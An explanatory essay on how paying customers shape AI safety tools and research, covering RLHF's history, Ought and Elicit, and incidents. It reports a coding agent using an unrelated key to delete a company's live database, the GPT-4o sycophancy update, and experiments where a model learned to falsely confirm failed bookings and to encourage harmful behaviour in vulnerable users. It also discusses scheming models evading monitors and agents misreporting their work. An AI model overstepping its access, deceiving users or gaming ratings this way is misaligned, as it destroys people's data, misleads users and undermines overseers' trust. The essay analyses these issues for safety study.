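# Commercial AI safety products and safety research: how paying customers shape safety tools

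## Safety tools, safety research and who pays for them

Companies sell some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) safety work, but other kinds have no obvious customer. A software firm will pay for a tool that stops its AI from deleting a database. It has little reason to pay for research on whether a future model would deceive its developers, even if deception turned out to be a far bigger danger. Since 2017, several companies have tried to fund safety work through sales, which has given their customers a say in which dangers get attention.

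In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, wiped the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test copy of the system when it hit a login problem. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because they were stored in the same volume. Railway later restored the data and, as Information Age reported, changed its interface so that the same deletion could not happen again. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a similar loss that October, when an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality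 competition.

Protection against accidents like that is easy to sell. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, knew what he had lost and which software had failed him. The firms that used PocketOS could see the loss too, because people were arriving to collect cars and some of the firms had no record of them. Railway had a reputation to protect and fixed its product within days. But customer complaints will not prompt anyone to study whether a model that does not exist yet would lie to its makers.

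### What safety work consists of

Safety research is work to understand and reduce the harm AI systems could do, including severe harms that have not yet happened. A safety product is a tool or service that a company sells to make AI systems safer or more reliable for the buyer. The two overlap a good deal, because a method for catching bad behaviour can first appear in a research paper and later be sold as part of a product.

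Much of this work now concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, with little supervision. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent has usually acted by the time anyone reads its explanation.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, warns that good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that in experiments some models have performed below their ability while being tested. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. For instance, researchers have found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safety training.

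A monitor is software that reads what an AI system does and flags or blocks harmful actions. A monitor placed between Cursor and Railway could have held the delete command until a person approved it.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. The PocketOS case shows why studying outputs alone may not be enough. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken. But a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, as Live Science pointed out, so the confession is poor evidence of what happened inside the model when it sent the command. Interpretability researchers try to study those internal workings directly. Their methods still rest on large simplifying assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the methods can mislead people who use them wrongly.

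Researchers say an AI system is scheming when it secretly pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Scheming is hard to build a product around because a model that schemed well would pass its evaluations and avoid triggering its monitor, and its users would have no reason to complain until the scheming was well advanced.

### Who might pay

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want to release models on time and have customers trust them. These aims conflict because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful competitor. Developers also want to keep governments satisfied. In September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*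 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main steps, including internal controls and an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work. By early December, the companies had agreed to hire that auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will therefore be paying for outside checks on their own safety work, partly to reassure others.

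Businesses that use AI want agents to do useful work without losing data or exposing the company to lawsuits. The security company Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and Information Age reported that 86 per cent of them expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. Rubrik has a commercial interest in that finding, but the worry has some basis, since PocketOS lost its database even though it had written explicit safety rules for its agent.

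Insurers want few, predictable claims, and they can change how customers behave. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how liability insurers make cover conditional on inspections and set premiums by risk, as they have long done for boilers and cars. The cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff told EconoFact (2026) that AI will touch nearly every type of risk that insurers now cover. Insurers ought therefore to be large buyers of evaluations. But Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that an insurer cannot price AI risk until the law settles who is liable when a system causes harm.

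Governments can buy safety tools for their own use, give grants for research, or pass rules that oblige others to pay. Hadfield and Freedman argue that only a government can set a minimum standard that binds everyone, and such a standard protects a careful developer from a competitor who skimps on safety. But a government may also want its national industry to beat foreign competitors. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the speaker argued that existing institutions are likely to spend too little on reducing the risk of human extinction, partly because much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries.

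The remaining funders are philanthropists, who can pay for work that has no buyer, including research on deception. They want to fund the work they judge will reduce risk the most for their money. Their funds are limited, which is one reason some people in the field look to business. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety cannot grow through philanthropy or regulation alone, and offers cybersecurity, which he puts at $300 billion a year, as the model. Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in for-profit safety companies. Such a fund puts money in early and expects to recover it from customers later, so the companies still need paying customers eventually. Ralston also concedes that some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions," a concession that deserves some weight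 because he has a fund to promote.

### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale. For example, a driver puts off fixing a smoky exhaust because the driver would pay for the whole repair, while the neighbours would get most of the cleaner air.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper, gives the example of AI software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Bias in the software hurts the accused, who did not choose it, more than the court that bought it. PocketOS is an intermediate case. The car rental firms had no part in its choice of coding agent, but they could take their business elsewhere, so Crane had reason to care about their losses as well as his own.

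The gap between what a safeguard is worth to society and what it is worth to a developer becomes very large when the risk is a catastrophe, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. Suppose also that the catastrophe would cause $16 trillion in damage, an estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States cited for scale in a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025). The safeguard is then worth $1.6 billion a year to society. But a developer with $100 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth only $10 million a year to its owners, and buying it would leave them $40 million a year worse off. A business that rents the model has even less at stake.

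Markets still encourage some safety work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents by how often they happen. Models frequently "hallucinate", or present invented claims as fact. This costs customers money and keeps models out of high-stakes jobs, so a firm that fixed it would win business, and competition alone should lead firms to spend plenty on the problem. Work on rare catastrophes brings no such reward. A start-up that is quickly spending its investors' money has more to fear from falling behind competitors this year than from a disaster that may never happen.

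Trout cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of such research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the total stayed about the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. That reading is reasonable, though the survey measured opinions about priorities, not spending.

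Externalities that benefit others also discourage investment. A company that makes a basic discovery about controlling AI pays the full cost up front, but competitors can soon use the idea. Trout lists these spillovers as one reason developers may underinvest in basic safety research, and they are also the usual argument for public grants.

Insurance premiums could in principle make developers pay some of the costs that fall on outsiders, and for small accidents they probably do. Cover for large accidents is more limited. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Even a company with several large policies seems unable to buy more than about $20 billion of total cover, roughly one eight-hundredth of the COVID-19 figure.

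*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied the views of 272 experts, who gave developers and governance bodies the main responsibility for most risks and considered the public the most vulnerable. Aviation and medicine have a similar split between those who could prevent harm and those who suffer it. In those industries, mandatory standards and liability law provide much of the protection that customers' choices cannot.

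### Safeguards that buyers cannot judge

A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as the flame retardant in a sofa. A family that never has a fire will never learn whether the chemical works, and would have been just as content with an untreated sofa.

Whether a safety tool has this problem depends mostly on how often the thing it prevents would otherwise happen. Suppose a firm's agents break something once a month on average, at random, and the firm installs a monitor. If the monitor were useless, the chance of a full year without an accident would be less than one in 100,000, so a quiet year is strong evidence that the monitor works, provided nothing else has changed. Now suppose the firm buys a safeguard against a disaster that has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The chance of ten years without the disaster would be about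 99% with a useless safeguard and 100% with a perfect one. The buyer therefore learns almost nothing from ten quiet years, and a seller of a useless safeguard can show the same clean record and charge less.

*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) models competition between AI services whose quality customers struggle to judge. Two firms each choose between a low-quality service and a high-quality one, which makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more. The better firm can buy an honest certificate of quality, but only some customers know how to read it. Under some conditions both firms end up offering low quality, even though people overall would be better off with one good provider. The model is purely theoretical, uses no market data, and covers AI services in general. Customers seem even less able to judge a safeguard against rare events, because an AI service's ordinary errors sometimes come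 to light.

Buyers can learn about some products by trying them, but nobody can test safeguards against catastrophe that way. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a simulated market of good and bad AI systems, in which participants who got no information about a system's quality had to learn from experience over repeated rounds.

When buyers can't judge a product's quality even after using it, the standard remedy is to ask an independent third party. Consumers of these products, known as credence goods, generally trust a third party more than the producer, according to a researcher quoted in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026). But the third party's work also has to be judged. Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled a government that wants to encourage audits of AI companies but cannot tell a good audit from a bad one. They found it "alarmingly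 easy" to set up incentives that prevent a sustainable market.

### Three questions about the companies that tried

Crane's experience suggests that some customers will pay for protection against AI agents that make mistakes. It is much less clear who would pay for protection against a scheming model, or whether income from the first kind of work could fund the second.

Paying customers may make safety tools better, and Railway's quick repair is a small example of how. Some founders go further and treat revenue as a useful test of whether research addresses a real problem. Much depends on transfer, meaning how much the lessons from today's customer problems also reduce risk from more capable systems. A monitor that blocks careless deletions would also block a deliberate one if the model didn't try to hide it. But if the model knew about the monitor and looked for a way around it, the monitor's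 good record with careless agents would be a poor guide to how well it would work.

Paying customers may pull a company's work away from the risks it was meant to reduce. This is called mission drift, a gradual shift of an organisation's effort from its stated purpose to what brings in money. Some founders have tried to guard against it by forming public benefit corporations, US for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Drift is hard to spot from outside because a company that has given up on its original research may sell the same product as one that is saving money to fund that research.

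## Training on human approval: a safety method that became a product, 2017 to 2025

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's opinions of its output. Safety researchers developed it in 2017 for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Within six years, OpenAI was using it to train its chatbot, ChatGPT. RLHF is a useful early test of whether customers make AI safer, because it trains a system to win approval, and some of the approval OpenAI later used came from its customers.

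### Learning from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, called a reward. That works for chess, where winning is easy to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the harder example of a robot scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define a good scramble in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot with a slightly wrong definition could score highly while making a mess. The paper links this difficulty to a larger worry that AI systems might pursue objectives at odds with human values.

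The method learns the reward from people. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system then trains to raise its score from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare.

The reward model's scores imply a probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

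P(A preferred) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

The reward model also makes the method cheap. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and the model rated the rest. On simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough for the system to perform nearly as well as ones that could see the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which nobody had written a reward for, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the system never got past the first level of Q\*bert,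 perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing.

In one test, researchers collected all the human comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model captured only part of what people wanted. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. To avoid such failures, people had to keep judging new behaviour as it appeared during training.

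### From the laboratory to customers

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that a first attempt to use the method with language models in 2017 looked unpromising. A larger team completed a project in 2019, and after a follow-up paper some team members began applying the results to OpenAI's products.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user asks. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, in a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and to rank the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scored answers. It then trained the language model on 31,000 more prompts to give answers that the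 reward model scored higher.

All 31,000 practice prompts came from customers trying out early versions on OpenAI's website. OpenAI left out data from customers running the model inside their own products. Customers therefore strongly influenced what the model practised, while contractors, following OpenAI's instructions, decided what counted as a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this aligned the model with a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general.

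The contractors then compared models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Between models of equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples to follow. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should only use information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

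InstructGPT and GPT-3 are both obsolete, but the differences between them are still informative. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it did no better on two standard tests of social bias. One likely reason is that a contractor can check a summary against the text beside it, whereas bias often shows only across many answers. For example, someone might have to read hundreds of stories to notice that the doctors in them are nearly always men.

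### Did it help safety?

Christiano defended RLHF research in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system (make it pursue what people intend) was to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can misjudge consequences and a model might act against them too quickly to be corrected. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to had no interest in these deeper flaws because they thought training on human judgement was too expensive. RLHF showed that it was affordable and provided components for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

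Critics thought that RLHF had mainly made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", since imitating good answers works nearly as well. One critic disagreed in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, which had drawn perhaps $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had caught on because it was free and easy to use when few people had noticed how good language models had become.

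The InstructGPT results give the critic some support. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a version on written demonstrations alone, and contractors preferred the full InstructGPT about 73% of the time, a clear difference in quality. But a less polished chatbot might also have become a hit, so this result doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from RLHF.

The two sides ended up closer on the size of the effect than they began. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was a rise of 2 to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that, and guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed very capable AI by one to four weeks. He put the effect of his own work from 2017 to 2020 at a few days. The critic thought the new money would do several times more harm than ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards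 human-level AI. All these figures are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. Still, if very capable AI arrived only weeks sooner, fairly modest progress on harder safety problems could justify that. The estimates don't show whether such progress followed, and Christiano himself warned against treating every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment.

Another objection was that RLHF hides problems. A model trained to look good may keep faults that its developers would otherwise have had to fix at a deeper level. Christiano doubted this, because companies could hide most of the same faults by cruder means. In 2025, however, OpenAI had to deal with a fault that its use of human approval had probably made worse.

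### The GPT-4o update

A company has to pay contractors for every rating, but its users will give ratings for free by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that training on user satisfaction suits a company's commercial interests, since satisfied people use the product more.

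OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company gave such ratings a larger role. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

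OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so the clicks are best regarded as one contributing cause. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

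Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its own researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI gave the good user results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good.

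Users also helped expose the fault, and their feedback after the release was one reason OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A small trial had favoured the new version, though wider use brought complaints. Both were customer feedback, but a click on one pleasant answer doesn't measure the same thing as an opinion formed over several days of flattery.

### Simulated users and a failed booking

Five months before the update, Williams and colleagues had published experiments in which training on user ratings went much more wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers. The researchers retrained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations across four kinds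 of use, including therapy-like conversations, political questions and help with bookings.

In the booking tests, the reservation software always failed, and users could not see the failure. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told them the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

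In the therapy tests, the researchers made only 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning that these users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else reasonable advice. It then scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Harm to 2% of users would barely change an average over all users.

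The researchers tried two fixes, and neither worked well. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking tests, this stopped the model from learning to lie about reservations, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to catch.

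No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. The booking test seems the most convincing, because even a user who isn't gullible might thank an assistant for a confirmation that later proves false. A study from the same year by Wen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with real people, whom models learned to mislead about factual and coding questions.

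### How much people like flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people prefer flattering answers. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

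Two experiments followed. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

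Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*, with another 801 participants. The experimenters told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted replies labelled as AI less, but flattery in those replies swayed their judgement just as much. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

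These experiments probably overstate the appeal of flattery itself. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would not want to return to an adviser like that, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that when replies had equivalent substance, people preferred the more receptive ones, which engage warmly with the other person's view. A company could therefore satisfy part of this demand by making its chatbot's tone warmer while keeping the criticism.

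Some customers dislike flattery enough to change their habits. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of online discussions, found users who had stopped conversing with chatbots and used them only for practical tasks. Many others believed that companies made chatbots flattering on purpose to keep users engaged. The study can't show how common such reactions are among users who never post about them.

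### What the ratings contain

If raters broadly preferred flattery, the preference should show up in the data that developers train on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for this preference in three collections of human ratings. They used an AI grader to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority view of three human judges 92% of the time.

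Raters had a weak overall preference for more agreeable answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, the more agreeable answer won 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one won 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 points in a collection rated by hired crowdworkers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a project that recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

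The exception matters for companies that learn from their customers. When users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap on Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points. Among the Community Alignment raters, the gap was slightly negative, meaning they leaned towards the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own messages, much as paying customers do, and people may be easier to flatter about their own disputes than about other people's. But the collections also differ in their questions and answers, so this comparison can't prove that customers are worse judges than recruited raters.

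Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. In an idealised form of RLHF, training changes the chance of each possible answer according to its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters pick the agreeing answer over the correct one 55% of the time. The 2017 scoring formula gives agreement about 0.2 points of extra reward. The model's rate of false agreement rises to 34% if β is 1 and to 76% if β is 10, although the raters' mild preference is the same in both cases.

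Real training is messier than this example, but Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement in their experiments too, and that this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. A developer could apply this penalty while still using human ratings, but would need more than users' ratings to identify the cases in which the user is wrong.

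A product can flatter people even when the ratings are clean. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, as a chatbot with a memory might, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Customers like a chatbot that remembers them, so a company has a commercial reason to keep the feature.

The evidence suggests that training on approval improves the qualities people can judge when they give a rating, such as whether an answer follows instructions or sticks to a supplied text. It can worsen the qualities they can't judge, where the product is a credence good, and it can also worsen answers they could judge when the accurate answer is unwelcome. Asking for ratings later would partly remedy this. A traveller who rates the booking assistant at the airport will give a more useful rating than one who has just read its false confirmation,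 provided the failure has come to light by then.

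## Ought and Conjecture: early attempts to support safety work with products, 2018 to 2026

People can't always judge an AI's answer by its results. A thirty-year forecast takes too long to test, and a doctor who asks whether any study contradicts a treatment may never learn that the AI missed one. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied how people could check an AI's reasoning in such cases, then built a research assistant called Elicit to put its answer into practice. Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, planned to fund its safety research by selling software that had little to do with it.

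Ought intended its product, Elicit, to embody its research, so customers who asked for changes to Elicit would also be changing the research, for better or worse. Conjecture intended its product only to fund its research, so its customers could neither divert the research nor improve it.

### Checking the steps

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* contrasts two ways of building an AI system. An outcome-based system learns from final results. A developer could train an AI business adviser on past hiring decisions and product launches, and reward whatever had led to higher returns. A process-based system follows steps that people understand and can check one at a time. Its developer would train the adviser to imitate decisions that a manager had examined the reasons for and judged sound before the results were known.

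Ought's main example was a person wondering whether to take iron supplements. The person clarifies the question, then searches for studies. For each study, they ask whether it covers people like them, whether it was a randomised trial, and whether it has serious flaws. They discard the studies that fail these checks and summarise the rest. Each step is small enough for someone to demonstrate it to an AI or correct the AI's attempt. Ought called this way of dividing a problem factored cognition.

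Ought preferred process-based systems because they could help with work that has no timely outcome to learn from, such as long-range policy, and because they seemed safer. A system trained on outcomes learns to raise its measured score, and for a very capable system, the easiest way to do that might be to tamper with the measurement. The simulated booking assistant that learned to report false confirmations is a small example. A supervisor who checked its steps would have seen that the reservation software had returned an error.

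Ought acknowledged the obvious risk that systems trained end to end on results would outperform process-based ones, as they had already overtaken carefully structured systems in image recognition and language processing. Developers would also be tempted to adjust each step to improve the overall score, until the steps no longer meant anything to a human reader. Ought wanted the know-how for process-based systems to be ready, even if they didn't win everywhere, so that people could switch to them for the most important uses if outcome-based systems began to cause trouble.

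### The plan for Elicit

In *Ought's theory of change*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) gave two tests of success for Elicit. First, it should greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world. Second, it should show that a system built from checked steps can keep working as it grows, which would teach the field something about building safe advanced AI. A popular research assistant could pass the first test without contributing anything to the second.

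Ought chose researchers as its first users partly because they already care how someone reached a conclusion. During 2021 it combined searching, summarising and classifying papers in a single literature review tool, Elicit, which about 1,500 people were using each month by the time of the post.

One reader asked whether Ought should put less effort into a commercially successful product and more into safe designs. Ought replied that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make money and would pursue commercial success only as far as this served its aims. The reader also worried that Elicit would speed up research on making AI more capable. Ought said it would counter this by concentrating on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, but admitted it was "not doing this very well today".

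### The sale to a new company

In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which bought the intellectual property. Such a sale is risky for a charity because the people who know the asset best often profit from a low price. Ought left the decision to Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Paul Christiano, three directors with no conflicting interest in the new company. They consulted non-profit lawyers and used an independent valuation. Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, later made a similar purchase from its own non-profit.

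Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years. If Elicit returned profits to its investors, Ought might resume its activities.

The new company raised $9 million in a seed round, a start-up's first large investment. The venture fund Fifty Years led the round, and the other investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of Novartis. By then, Elicit said more than 200,000 researchers were using its product every month, more than a hundred times the number Ought gave in its 2022 post.

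### What paying users wanted

A month after the spin-off, Elicit said it still hoped to make AI safer by helping people reason better about important decisions and by showing users, companies and frontier developers that process-based systems worked in practice. Customers had an active part in this plan, because they were then expected to learn to demand transparency from other AI products.

Elicit's customers demanded transparency for practical reasons. In February 2025 the company raised another $22 million to expand beyond universities, and launched a tool for systematic reviews, which gather all the evidence on a question under fixed rules and account for what they leave out. If a researcher can't explain why a paper was excluded, the review is defective.

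In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Jungwon Byun said customers needed to know that the fifth document in a batch and the 9,999th had received the same treatment. Her co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller described an informal test in which he asked AI research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he then asked how many papers they had actually analysed, he said, they readily reported that they had not done all 100. He was describing his competitors' products and gave no detailed results, but the failure is plausible because a reader of the finished report could not have noticed the missing papers.

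Elicit deals with this by having its AI agent write a short program in a language the company designed for the purpose. Ordinary software then runs the program, sending every paper through the same steps. This prevents the AI from silently skipping a paper, though it can still misread one.

Buyers of a literature review cannot fully judge its quality even after reading it, so Elicit's customers paid for a record of how the work was done. Drug companies had a particularly strong reason to want one, because they must justify their claims to regulators and to the insurers and health services that pay for medicines. In this case, commercial demand matched Ought's research agenda.

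The product seems to have improved a good deal as a result. In May 2026 Elicit published its accuracy on 994 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful summaries of medical evidence. It reported 95% for finding relevant papers, 97% for screening their abstracts, 99% for screening full texts and 96% for extracting data. These are the company's own figures. If each percentage is the share of relevant material that survives a step, and errors at different steps are unrelated, about 88% survives all four. The separate figures suggest that the search is the weakest step, which a single score for the finished review would not show.

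### Who gets the help

Revenue strongly influenced where Elicit applied its methods. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), taken from an investor update, states that "we can't start with problems that don't have good revenue potential". The company also wanted problems that mattered in themselves and resembled the ones it ultimately cared about. After trying several fields, it settled on health economics, the work drug companies do to estimate whether a medicine is worth its cost. By April 2026 it had contracts with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies.

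Health economics resembles harder policy questions in that it combines science, economics and regulation, and there is no quick way to check the answer. But Elicit told its investors that the fit was imperfect. Much of the work is persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile, which the company thought it could partly offset by helping regulators too. The field is also not central to managing the risks of AI, except for defending against AI-assisted biological threats. And people deciding how to govern advanced AI often have nothing comparable to the clinical data that health economists rely on.

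Ought said in 2022 that it would concentrate on safety researchers, especially conceptual ones. Elicit's *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed* recommends the product mainly for fields with experiments and concrete results, particularly biomedicine. Safety researchers can still use Elicit, and academics remain its largest group of users, but the company's choice of markets is now far from what Ought promised. This is fairly mild mission drift. Elicit says it intends to expand into government and policy, and Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that a company that simply followed its user numbers would probably fail to achieve its mission. It is unclear whether the expansion will come soon enough to influence major decisions about AI, and the company itself thinks time is short.

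### What remains of the research agenda

Ought had hoped to influence how developers train the most powerful AI. Elicit now uses models from frontier developers, which Stuhlmüller describes as trained on outcomes, and adds its own process checks. It still trains some models itself, mostly to make routine steps cheaper. Elicit therefore applies Ought's process-based approach to using AI models, but has not shown that the approach can replace the usual way of training them.

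Checking a finished model is much easier than checking answers well enough to train a model on the results. Stuhlmüller pointed out that someone checking a finished model can make progress with imperfect tests, such as whether its claims are consistent with each other, because each test catches some errors. If a developer used the same tests as a reward in training, training would push the model strongly toward answers that pass without being right. Elicit's customers pay for the easier kind of checking, and their contracts give the company little reason to attempt the harder kind.

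Some of what Elicit has learned should still transfer to more capable systems. Around 2021, Ought built a tool for displaying the long sequences of steps that language models take. Ought found that reading the steps from start to finish was a poor way to find mistakes, and that testing whether a conclusion changed sensibly when the assumptions changed often helped more. Stuhlmüller also recommends looking at the actions a model takes while it works. If a model assesses a study's methods without opening the methods section, its file requests will show this, whatever the model writes about its reasoning.

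A company could use that kind of check on a coding agent that claims to have tested its work. The check would be less effective against a scheming model, which could open the right section and then misreport its contents.

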